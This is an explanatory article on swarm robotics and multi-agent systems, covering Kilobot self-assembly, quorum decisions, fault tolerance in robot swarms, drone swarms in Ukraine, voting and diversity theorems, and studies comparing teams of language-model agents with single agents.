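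The finished star is not emergent in the strict sense, since every robot stores a picture of it, but some of the problems were. Traffic jams formed behind slow robots. Robots following the edge also knocked into stationary ones, leaving sharp corners that caused more collisions. Idealised models of robot swarms do not predict either effect.

Rare faults also become common in large swarms. If each robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault in any hour, ten robots will probably get through a 12-hour run without one, while 1,024 robots will have about 12. A Kilobot cannot sense that it has stalled, but its program can infer this if the robot is trying to move and its distances to its neighbours stay the same. The program can then restart the motors or signal the other robots to go around. The team found these checks between neighbours essential. In *Autonomous robots* (2014), a Harvard news release,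 Nagpal says that simulation "can only go so far" and that tests on real robots helped the team recognise and prevent large-scale failures.

More recent work has moved trained controllers from simulation to hardware with some success. *On Swarm Leader Identification using Probing Policies* (2025) describes an outside robot trained to find the leader of a swarm by approaching its members and watching how they react. The robot was trained on simulated swarms of 15 and tested on groups of seven or eight real robots. In one trial it found the leader within 100 seconds. Having a leader is therefore a risk, because an attacker could learn which robot to disable.

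*Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (2026) describes a decentralised controller that achieved success rates of 96 to 100 per cent in simulated flights through obstacles, with groups of 10 to 100 drones. It then flew 29-gram drones indoors and larger ones in woodland without GPS, with no retraining. The computing time per drone did not grow with group size. However, the 100-drone results come from simulation, and the Kilobots had problems at large scale that had not appeared in smaller groups.

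### Collective choice by quorum

A swarm sometimes has to make one choice together, such as which of two sites to move to. It can do this without a leader by using a quorum, which means the whole group commits to an option once a minimum number of members are there. Şahin describes bacteria that begin to glow only when their population reaches a critical size. In 2005 he called quorum sensing a fundamental problem that swarm robotics had yet to face.

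The best-known example is the honeybee. When part of a colony leaves to found a new nest, it hangs in a cluster while a few hundred scouts look for a hole in a tree. A scout that finds a good one returns and dances to indicate its location, dancing longer for a better site. Other scouts then inspect the site and may dance for it too. Once enough scouts, probably a few dozen, are at one site at the same time, they return and signal the cluster to prepare for flight. Thomas Seeley and Kirk Visscher tested this by putting five good nest boxes close together in place of one. The scouts spread out across the boxes, so they took longer to gather in sufficient numbers at any single box, and the swarm left later.

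A larger quorum makes the group's choice slower but more accurate. Suppose scouts arrive one at a time, each independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the better of two sites, and the first site to reach the quorum wins. The group chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time with a quorum of one, 68 per cent with a quorum of three and 81 per cent with a quorum of ten, but a quorum of ten can take up to 19 arrivals. Real scouts are less independent because the dances influence where they go, but their own inspections limit how far one bee's mistake can spread.

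Robots can approximate a quorum by counting opinions nearby. Gabriele Valentini and his colleagues had 100 Kilobots choose between two areas. Each robot advertised its current choice, for longer if the area was better, and then switched to the majority choice among the messages it had recently received. The number of neighbours each robot consulted influenced the result most. Consulting more made the decision faster but less accurate.

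More communication can also make it harder for a group to change its decision. In later experiments with Kilobots, a swarm adapted better to a new, superior option when its robots had a shorter communication range. The few robots that had found the new site were outvoted wherever they went when the range was long, but could win over a small neighbourhood first when it was short. An ant colony that stays on the long branch of a bridge after a shorter one opens has a similar problem.

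### How well swarms cope with faulty and dishonest members

Şahin gives the usual argument that swarms are robust: other members can replace a lost one, there is no central controller to destroy, simple robots break less often than complex ones, and many sensors together give a clearer signal than one. Winfield and Nembrini observed in *Safety in Numbers* that researchers often claimed swarms were robust but less often supported the claim with analysis.

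Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the claim by disabling robots in a working swarm. Ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots, had to travel together to an infrared beacon. Each could detect whether the beacon was shining on it or blocked by another robot, but not the beacon's direction. A robot turned away when another came too close, and turned back towards the group if it had gone 2.5 seconds without turning away. Robots lit by the beacon kept slightly more distance from others than robots in shadow did. This difference made the group drift towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute, as long as at least five robots were working.

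Bjerknes and Winfield measured how long the group took to leave its failed robots behind:

| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| One robot, if it did not slow the group at all (baseline) | 328 seconds |
| One robot fails completely | 387 seconds |
| Two robots fail completely | 453 seconds |
| One robot loses only its motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots lose only their motors | 1,279 seconds, but the group reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

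A robot whose motors have failed can hold back the rest of a swarm. It still sends infrared signals, and the rule that keeps the group together makes working robots turn back towards it. Bjerknes and Winfield call this anchoring. In some runs, as many as three working robots stayed behind with the broken ones. A robot that has failed completely sends no signals, so the others treat it only as an obstacle.

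In their model, this gets worse as the swarm grows. A swarm of N robots moves at a speed proportional to 1/√N and has a diameter proportional to √N, so the time it needs to clear a broken robot is proportional to N, or about 88 × N seconds based on the 879 seconds for ten robots. Failures also happen N times as often as for a single robot, so the expected number of new failures during one recovery grows with N². The model assumes that a robot runs for eight hours on average before failing and that the swarm can cope if no more than 10 per cent of its robots have failed.

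With ten robots, recovery takes about 15 minutes, during which 0.3 further failures are expected and the group can tolerate one. With 40 robots, recovery takes almost an hour, and 4.9 further failures are expected, but the group can tolerate only four. In the model, reliability is about 90 per cent for 20 robots but only 50 per cent for 40. If each robot lasted 24 hours on average, a swarm of 70 could reach 90 per cent reliability.

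The exact sizes are uncertain because the experiments used only ten robots, the 10 per cent limit is an estimate, and the model treats every fault as the worst kind. The result is also about tasks that depend on robots interacting. If warehouse robots each carry their own shelves and one breaks, the group mostly loses that robot's work, unless it blocks an aisle. But Bjerknes and Winfield are right that a single counterexample refutes the idea that swarms are robust by default.

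*Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016) concludes that adding more robots cannot solve the problems that partly failed ones cause. The swarm needs a way to detect and deal with these robots, which Bjerknes and Winfield compare to an immune system. In Millard's approach, robots detect faults in one another using internal models of how a robot should behave. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes predicting faults before they happen. The Kilobots already detect faults with simple checks between neighbours, but a robot that still moves and communicates almost normally is harder to detect.

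Dishonest robots are an even harder problem, because their messages may look normal. In the earlier example, robots chose between two sites with a quorum of ten. If four dishonest robots go straight to the worse site and stay there, that site needs only six honest visitors to reach the quorum. The chance of a correct choice falls from 81 per cent to 40 per cent, even though every honest robot judges as well as before. José Halloy and his colleagues produced a similar effect in animals by putting a few small robots among cockroaches, which normally prefer dark shelters. The robots smelled like cockroaches and were programmed to prefer the lighter of two shelters. The mixed groups chose the lighter shelter much more often than cockroaches did alone.

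Volker Strobel, Eduardo Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo proposed using a blockchain, a tamper-resistant shared record, to defend against false reports. In their simulations, robots recorded their votes on it and synchronised their copies when they met, and a common program discounted suspicious votes. This made the group more resistant to false reports, but each robot had to store and process more information. The method also does not verify that a plausible report is true, and the group may need a separate defence against an attacker who can add many robots to it.

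### Drone swarms in the field

According to IRIDIA's overview, nobody had yet adopted swarm robotics to solve real-world problems. The overview mentions a lack of convincing outdoor demonstrations, of good ways for an operator to interact with a swarm, and of any business case showing that swarms would be cheaper. Outdoor demonstrations have since improved. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Tran, 2026) describes 140 outdoor vehicle flights, including six with a swarm of eight drones. Its collision verification method is based on reachability, the set of positions a drone could reach in the next few moments. If two drones' sets overlap, they may collide. Tran found that the method's success depended heavily on how well its assumptions matched the details of the real hardware.

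*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) addresses drones that drop out without warning. Each drone claims a place in the formation, and the claim fades like an ant's pheromone unless the drone renews it. When a drone goes silent, its place becomes free without any drone having to announce the loss. Progress has been slower underwater, where communication is difficult. *A Comprehensive Review of Bio-Inspired Approaches to Coordination, Communication, and System Architecture* (2026) finds that few swarms have reached sustained field operation.

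The largest claims about deployment come from the war in Ukraine, where people use "swarm" loosely. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes commentators for routinely applying the word to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. Many drones launched at once are not a swarm unless they coordinate with one another.

One drone system in use at the front clearly relies on central planning. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), an operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The drones fly without GPS, and the operator can switch between them and takes manual control for the last few minutes. The ministry reports that the technology helped one battalion double its cargo deliveries within a month, but this is not evidence for decentralised control.

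Other systems give the drones more to do. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* describes Pasika, a system that lets drones find their own way to an area and circle there, communicating by radio, until an operator tells them to strike. The Ukrainian-US company Swarmer has used one scout drone and two bombers under a single operator. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers then attack it automatically. Swarmer says it has tested groups of up to 25 drones.

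Sources disagree about whether Ukraine already has drone swarms. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, write that it does, but Alex Fink is Swarmer's chief executive. In an AFP report from May 2026, published in The Standard as *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*, the head of Ukraine's defence AI centre said that swarms were still in testing. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells other kinds of drone autonomy, called them "totally overhyped". Small groups of drones with some coordination are in use, but the large, self-organising swarms that the word suggests are not yet an established capability.

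The Straits Times reports that Russian V2U attack drones have wings of different colours, which set the order in which they attack. If the second drone sees the first one miss, it takes over the target. The drones coordinate by local sensing, though someone assigns the order before launch. Errors can spread, because a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn, and others then follow it.

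| System | What the drones or robots decide | What people or a central program decide | Decentralised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical drone light show | Only how to stay on course | Every path | No |
| Kilobots | When to move, where to go and where to stop | The shape and its starting point | Yes |
| Ukraine's multi-drone control | How to follow the route | The routes, and manual control at the end | No |
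| Pasika | Their paths to the area | The area and the targets | Partly |
| V2U | Whether to take over a target | The order of attack | Partly |

Decentralised coordination is also separate from the choice of targets. A drone can choose a target without contact with other drones, and a swarm can coordinate an attack on a target that a person chose. In *Lethal algorithms*, McAuliffe reports that the V2U can select its own targets and that versions from late 2025 had no external communications hardware. But The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites an assessment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, which found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that independently finds, selects and attacks targets. The think tank also notes that people still steered the ground robots by remote control in a December 2024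 operation near Kharkiv that involved no infantry.

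## Why a group can outperform its members

People often claim that a multi-agent system can solve problems that no single system can. The claim is true if "single system" means one member of the group. One robot cannot be in fifty aisles at once, and one bee cannot inspect every hollow tree in a forest. But the warehouse with a central planner is also a single system, and it has all fifty robots. Whether a group does better than a system like that depends on where its advantage comes from. There are four main sources:

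- Reach: the members have information, sensors or permissions in different places.
- Time: the members work in parallel.
- Pooling: the group averages its members' estimates or takes a vote.
- Selection: the members make many attempts, and the group keeps the best.

A honeybee swarm choosing a nest uses all four. Its scouts search many places at once, and the quorum combines their judgements to pick one site.

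### Reach and the central-controller objection

Take any group of agents that does a task well. A central controller could do the task at least as well, as follows:

1. Give the controller everything that any agent observes, at the moment the agent observes it.
2. Let the controller run a copy of each agent's program, feeding each copy only the observations and messages that the agent would have had.
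3. Have each robot or other device carry out the action that its copy chooses.

A central controller with full information and enough computing power can match any group of agents by directing each one to act as it would have acted on its own. It can also improve on the group's result by combining observations that no single member has together. For example, two robots that see the same free loading dock may both head for it, whereas a controller would send one of them elsewhere. The best plan available to such a controller is therefore never worse than the best decentralised one, so there is no problem that only a group can solve.

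The logic is sound, so a group's advantage has to come from conditions in which no controller can carry out these steps. One such condition is limited communication. If each of the fifty robots has a camera that produces 5 megabits a second, the controller has to receive and process 250 megabits a second, whereas a robot that interprets its own images needs only a few bytes to report that aisle 7 is blocked. Another is delay. If sending an image and getting a command back takes half a second, a robot moving at two metres a second travels a metre before it can react to a person stepping out.

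A language-model agent acting as the controller can hold only a limited amount of text in its context window. Fifty reports of 100,000 tokens each come to 5 million tokens, five times the capacity of a 1-million-token window. Fifty agents can each read one report and send the controller a 1,000-token summary, for a total of 50,000 tokens. But a single agent could also read the reports one after another and keep notes, so the group mainly saves time. Either method can lose a detail that looks unimportant in one report and matters only when combined with information from another report.

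Privacy or security can rule out a controller. The law may forbid two hospitals from pooling patient records but let an agent at each answer specific questions from the other. A company may also split permissions, giving one agent access to the payroll and another to the source code, so that an attacker who takes over one agent does not get both. A controller that held both permissions would remove that protection.

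Reliability is a weaker argument for using a group than it looks, because giving each robot its own controller does not by itself reduce the average loss. Suppose a central controller runs fifty warehouse robots and is down 1 per cent of the time, stopping them all. If each robot has its own controller with the same failure rate, the warehouse still loses 1 per cent of its capacity on average. But if the failures are independent, the chance that more than five robots are down at once is only about 1 in 90,000. This is valuable when a total stop would be a disaster, though a standby controller might achieve much the same for less money. The benefit also depends on the failures being independent, which they are not if every robot has the same bug.

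### Time and Amdahl's law

Parallel work saves time only on the parts of a task that agents can do simultaneously. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and n agents split the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 5 per cent of a task must be done in sequence, 100 agents finish it 16.8 times as fast as one. Adding more agents can never make it more than 20 times as fast, because the sequential part alone takes a twentieth of the time one agent needs for the whole task.

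The law leaves out the time that coordination takes. If each agent adds 0.1 per cent of the original time, for instance because an orchestrator has to read the agents' reports one by one, the group is fastest at about 31 agents and gets slower as more are added.

| Agents | Speed-up with 5% serial work | Speed-up with coordination costs added |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 9.0 |
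| 100 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 0.95 |

The extra speed can be expensive. Without coordination overhead, 100 agents finish in 5.95 per cent of the original time, which adds up to almost six times as many agent-hours. A user who pays for each agent by the hour pays for all of those hours, even if the token count hardly changes.

Agents can work in parallel without deciding separately. A central planner can send out fifty robots at once, and a single program can run on many processors. Separate decisions save more time only when waiting for the controller is part of the serial work.

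### Pooling and the effective number of agents

The classic argument for voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a group has to choose between two options, one of them correct, and each voter is independently right with probability p. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises towards 1 as the group grows. With p = 0.6, a majority of three voters is right 65 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 about 75 per cent, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

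The theorem also implies that when p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be correct. Eleven voters who are each right 40 per cent of the time produce a correct majority only 25 per cent of the time. Averaging numerical estimates is similarly limited, because it reduces random error but not any bias that the estimates share. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates, so the average of 100 independent estimates has a tenth of the random error of a single estimate.

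Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the agents are always right or wrong together. The variance of the share of correct votes is then

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent voters the second factor would be 1. The number of independent voters that would give the same variance is therefore

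effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

One hundred agents with r = 0.1 count as about nine independent agents, and a thousand count as 9.9. The effective number cannot exceed 1/r, which is 10 here. If each of the hundred agents is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 73 per cent of the time by a standard approximation, slightly less often than a majority of 11 equally accurate independent voters. Even a weak tendency to fail on the same cases therefore removes most of the benefit of a large vote. Copies of one language model are likely to share mistakes, as a later section shows.

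### The Ringelmann scaling law

In research published in 1913, Maximilien Ringelmann measured how hard people pulled on a rope in groups of up to eight, and found that the pull per person fell as the group grew. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for a similar pattern in teams of language models. They started from the formula for the effective number but let the correlation change with team size N, as r = c·N^(−β). The team's efficiency, meaning its effective number divided by N, is then

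R(N) = 1 / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The parameter c sets the level of correlation, and β sets how quickly that correlation falls as the team grows. If β is 0, the effective number levels off at 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, the effective number keeps growing, but more and more slowly. It grows in proportion to the team's size only if β is at least 1.

Bertalanič and Fortuna estimate the two parameters from small teams:

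1. Give the same questions, at least 200 of them, to teams of two, three and five agents.
2. For each question, calculate the entropy H of the final answers in bits, and take 2^H as the effective number. This is 1 if all the agents agree and 5 if five agents give five different answers.
3. Average over the questions and divide by the team size to get R(N).
4. Find the c and β that fit these values best, by least squares.

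Their main experiment used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in teams of up to 30. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice, and the team's answer was the most common one. In the debate condition, the agents saw one another's answers before revising. In the self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own earlier answer, presented as if it came from a teammate. The results for 30 agents were:

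| Task | Condition | c | β | Effective number | Team accuracy | One agent's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical word problems | Debate | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.79 | 26.4% | 10.0% |
| Numerical word problems | Self-correction | 0.34 | 0.25 | 6.10 | 28.2% | 10.0% |
| College-level multiple choice | Debate | 0.85 | 0.00 | 1.12 | 57.9% | 55.5% |
| College-level multiple choice | Self-correction | 0.84 | 0.01 | 1.21 | 58.7% | 55.5% |
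| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | Debate | 0.81 | 0.00 | 1.15 | 31.8% | 30.3% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice | Self-correction | 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.29 | 31.3% | 30.3% |

Debate made the answers more alike without making the team detectably more accurate than self-correction did. The large gain on word problems came from revising. Voting on the agents' first answers was no more accurate with 30 agents than with two. In a third condition, the agents saw answers to unrelated questions, and c and β on the word problems were almost the same as for self-correction. The published token counts imply that debate also used far more input, about 115,000 tokens per word problem for a team of 30, against about 8,500 for self-correction.

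The effective numbers count different answers, which is not the same as independent evidence. Thirty independent agents that all answer correctly would score 1, so the score tends to fall as a model gets better. On a question with four options the score can't exceed 4, so the multiple-choice results have a built-in ceiling. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore also measured how much agents tended to be right or wrong on the same questions. By that measure, β was close to 0 in every condition, and the ceiling for self-correction on word problems was only about 1.4. Most of the different answers behind the 6.10 were wrong.

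Agents can also fail together because a question is hard. Adjusted for difficulty, the correlation on the college-level questions was 0.74 with debate, 0.33 with self-correction and 0.04 with unrelated answers. The adjusted figures are better evidence that reading one another's answers makes agents less independent.

Parameters fitted on teams of up to five predicted the effective numbers of larger teams with an average error of 5 to 12 per cent for three models. The simpler formula with a constant correlation did nearly as well, with errors of 7 to 14 per cent, so β improves the predictions only a little. A worked example in the appendix is also inconsistent, because it lists efficiencies of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.65 for teams of two, three and five, but the c and β derived from them give 0.64, 0.47 and 0.31.

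Teams that mixed three model families had a lower c, which raised the estimated ceiling on the college-level questions from about 1.2 to 1.9. β remained 0, so the ceiling was still there, although the abstract describes the result as escaping the hard ceiling. The mixed teams of 30 answered only 44.5 per cent of those questions correctly, compared with 57.9 per cent for the Qwen teams. The comparison is rough because the mixed teams answered a smaller set of questions, but it suggests that variety did not make up for weaker members.

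In these experiments, every team answered short questions using agents with identical roles and no tools, and most teams used small models. The law does not cover teams that divide up a long task, which benefit from covering more material or finishing sooner. For those teams, agreement between members is irrelevant.

### Selection

Selection can succeed where voting fails, because it needs only one member to be right. In the earlier example of five copies that each solve a problem 30 per cent of the time, a perfect verifier raised the success rate to 83 per cent. If the copies voted instead, and those that failed all gave the same wrong answer, the majority would be right only 16 per cent of the time.

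The benefit of more attempts therefore depends largely on the verifier. *The more the merrier?* concludes that large groups may not be preferable for complex problems of "low demonstrability", where it is hard to show that a proposed solution is right. On such problems, more attempts produce more plausible wrong answers to choose from.

One agent could make all five attempts itself, so using several agents helps selection only if their attempts differ more than one agent's repeated attempts would, or if there is no time to make them in sequence. Keeping the attempts separate may not be best either. Yahosseini and Moussaïd (2020), in *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains*, compared groups whose members worked independently, with the best solution kept, to chains in which each person built on the previous person's solution. Which method did better depended on the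 complexity of the problem and on an aspect of individual skill.

### Does diversity beat ability?

If a group gains from members who fail in different places, choosing varied members might work better than choosing the best ones. Hong and Page (2004) argued this with a simulation and a theorem in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

The simulation uses a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100, and agents search for a high value. Each agent is an ordered list of three different numbers from 1 to 12. An agent with the list (1, 4, 11) looks one point ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its three jumps leads to one. There are 1,320 such agents. In a group, each agent starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no member can find a higher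 value.

Hong and Page ranked the agents by their average result when working alone, then compared a group of the ten best with a group of ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the best ten averaged 92.56 and the random ten 94.53. The best agents tended to have similar lists, so they got stuck in the same places. With groups of twenty, the gap was smaller, with the best agents averaging 93.78 and the random ones 94.72.

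The theorem assumes that no agent can always find the best point, that some agent can improve on any other point, and that one agent is the best of all. Under these conditions, a large enough random group will do better than an equally large group of the best performers from a sufficiently big pool. Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), raised several objections:

- The theorem is false as stated. If two points have the same value, agents can move back and forth between them without improving, and she gives a counterexample with four points and three agents.
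- With that error fixed, it is trivial. Suppose there are six kinds of agent. Fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, and by assumption all six together always find the best point. The best fifty out of 10,000 draws will almost certainly be fifty copies of the single best agent, which sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares the full set of agents with clones of one.
- The simulation does not meet the theorem's conditions, so the theorem cannot explain it.
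- The simulation shows the value of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than the median random group.

The most damaging objection is that the theorem is trivial. Hong and Page had acknowledged that the identical copies came from the simplified version they published, and wrote that in a more general version the best agents are only similar. But even a general theorem would have little relevance to small teams, because the result depends on drawing very large numbers of agents.

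The simulation has held up better. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated it with groups of nine, and the random group won in 97.6 per cent of 1,000 runs. They consider the problem with ties easy to fix, and report that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones, contrary to Thompson's last point. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls her mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, though it finds value in her discussion of randomness. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) supports Thompson and offers a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity.

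Grim and colleagues also found a more basic reason not to generalise from the simulation. Its "best" agents are lucky rather than expert, because the values are random and an agent that does best on one circle is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. When they made neighbouring points similar in value, so that skill could carry over from one problem to another, groups of experts usually won. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* likewise concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models do not reliably show when.

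The case for choosing varied members is therefore strongest when the most able candidates get stuck in the same places and the group can recognise an improvement when someone finds one. The simulation meets both conditions by design. As Thompson points out, a single program that checked all 2,000 points would beat every group in the simulation, but this works only because the problem is tiny. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, adding cities soon creates too many possible routes to check one by one, so it matters where a searcher gets stuck.

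## Teams of language-model agents against one agent

Researchers have recently tested whether teams of language-model agents still beat one agent when both have the same budget. The result depends mainly on the task. One agent does at least as well as a team on short reasoning questions. Small teams usually do better on long tasks where a program can score each attempt, though part of their gain comes from making more attempts.

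### The case for one agent

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect one agent to do at least as well as a team. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team's members write to one another after reading C. The messages come only from C, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than C does:

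I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Let Y be the correct answer to a task, C the full context given to a single agent, and M the messages a team of agents produces from that context. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context does, so I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. The lowest error rate possible from C is therefore no higher than the lowest possible from M. Like the central controller in the previous section, the single agent can always match the team by writing the team's messages itself.

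The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, but language models often overlook relevant passages in long inputs. Such an agent effectively works from a damaged copy of C, and a team's messages may preserve more of what matters than that copy does. The inequality also doesn't cover messages that report something new. If an agent runs a program and posts the result, M contains information that was not in C.

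Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on multi-hop questions, which require several facts in a chain, such as the capital of the country where a certain author was born. They gave four models the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for reasoning before its final answer, whether it worked alone or as part of a team. The teams followed one of five designs. In the sequential design, which is the closest to a single agent, a planner splits the question into steps, each worker passes its result to the next, and a last agent writes the answer. In debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other. In parallel roles, a solver, a fact extractor, a sceptic and a second solver all work on the full question. Average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions was as follows:

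| Limit on thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential team | Debate | Parallel roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

Tran and Kiela discount the results at 100 tokens because that is too few for the models to reason usefully. At 1,000 tokens, one agent scores three points higher than the best of these teams. At 10,000, it leads the debate and parallel-role teams by less than one point. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that a single agent is at least as good as a team than the claim in the paper's title, that single agents outperform teams.

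If anything, the budget favours the teams, because it excludes prompts, so the messages that team members read from one another don't count towards it. Systems also didn't have to use the whole budget. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used an average of 220 to 290 when it worked alone and 480 to 570 in a sequential team, though these counts are approximate.

The individual answers suggest why the sequential team lost. On 124 of the 1,175 questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent was right and the team was wrong, while the reverse was true of 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other names as the single agent. This sometimes led it to an answer the single agent had missed, but more often the team drifted away from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

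Tran and Kiela tested the assumption about context by damaging the input, and the sequential team beat the single agent only when the damage was severe. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, but the team did clearly better at 70 per cent. The team also came out ahead when they replaced 70 per cent of the tokens with a mask symbol. The single agent kept a small edge when they deleted tokens, and it always stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences.

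Using more tokens does not guarantee that a team will beat a single agent either. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) let groups of up to eight agents discuss exam questions for three rounds, without keeping total token use equal. With large models, accuracy typically rose at first and then fell, while token use grew with the square of the group's size. In a version that kept the length of the text constant, one model's accuracy in abstract algebra was 61 per cent with two agents, 73 per cent with four and 65 per cent with eight. These figures come from 17 questions asked three times each, so the fall from four agents to eight amounts to four answers out of 51. The models were from 2024, and the smaller ones never gained reliably from discussion.

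A single agent with one long prompt can replace some teams and use fewer tokens. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, Li (2026) rewrote three small teams, one of them made up of a coder, a critic and a refiner, as single requests with the roles as labelled steps. On average, the single agent used 54 per cent fewer tokens and took half the time. Its accuracy was 2 points lower on school mathematics and 4 points higher on multi-hop questions. Both versions scored 100 per cent on programming, but that test only checked whether the code was valid Python syntax.

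According to Li, a single agent can replace a team if the team's agents can take turns without losing information, share their whole history and run on the same model. The replacement fails if the agents need private information, opposing goals, different models or independent parallel attempts. The strongest evidence for teams concerns such independent attempts.

### The best-of-many model

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to use 100 agents: all working alone, in ten teams of ten, or in one team. In each case, a verifier scored the solutions and the best one counted. The 12 tasks included writing fast programs for graphics chips, locating the source of groundwater pollution and completing a machine-checked proof. Each agent worked for 12 hours, or six on one cybersecurity task. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B,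 a fairly small open model. The teams were flat, with no manager, and their members shared information as peers through a forum where any agent could post and read notes.

A simple formula predicts the best score from N attempts. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then the expected best score is

V ≈ μ + σ·a(N)

Here a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for one draw, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. Early attempts therefore add much more than late ones. An attempt can be the work of one agent or a whole team, and each attempt by a team of ten uses ten agents' worth of budget.

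In one task, agents had to write a program that sorts the nodes of a network into categories, and the verifier scored it from 0 to 100. With a budget of 100 agents, the formula gives:

| Use of 100 agents | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Attempts N | a(N) | Predicted best | Measured best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 agents alone | 52.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 2.51 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 10 | 1.54 | 92.1 | 95.1 |

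With fewer attempts, the gain from picking the best attempt falls from 29.6 points to 13.1, but the teams' mean is 26.9 points higher, which more than makes up for the loss.

Selection also explains part of that higher mean, because a team's score is its best member's score. The best of ten agents working separately averaged 69.1 on this task, 17 points above a single agent, so sharing accounts for the other 9.9 points of the team's lead. Sharing may add nothing in smaller teams. Two agents that shared a forum for six hours averaged 57.4, and the better of two separate agents averaged 57.6. Both did better than one agent working for 12 hours, which averaged 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 at the end.

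Ten teams of ten agents beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The best team's score was on average 27 per cent higher than the best single agent's, but much of this gain came from the proof task, where the best team filled 54.8 per cent of the gaps in the proof and the best single agent filled 19.0 per cent. The average gain on the other 11 tasks was about 12 per cent. One team of ten did worse than the best of ten separate agents on four tasks, so the teams' advantage is less reliable when only one team can be run.

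### Why one team of 100 does worse than ten teams of ten

A single team of 100 agents makes only one attempt, so its expected score is its mean (a(1) = 0), and it has no other runs to make up for a poor one. It would have to average more than 92 on the network task to match ten teams of ten.

Adding agents to a team does not reliably raise its average score. Wang and colleagues ran teams of 64 and 100 agents on four tasks, and the larger teams had a lower average score on all four. They think agents in large teams settle on one approach too early. In a smaller team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a peer's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying helps the rest of a small team catch up with its best member, but it can leave a large team running many copies of the same search. The extra agents then add less, just as extra voters add less when their errors are correlated. Separate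 teams cannot copy one another, so a bad early choice affects only one of them.

With 100 agents, ten teams of ten beat one large team by 8 to 30 per cent on those four tasks. On two of them, the large team also did worse than the best of 100 separate agents. But ten is not always the best size, since two teams of 50 both scored the maximum of 100 on the network task.

The evidence about large teams is limited, because teams of 64 or 100 agents ran at most twice per task. The forum may also have hurt their performance, since its index showed members only the newest 100 titles and any unread posts, while small teams could see the whole index. The results therefore do not show that every large team would get worse, and a large team with better ways to search and organise its messages might avoid the decline.

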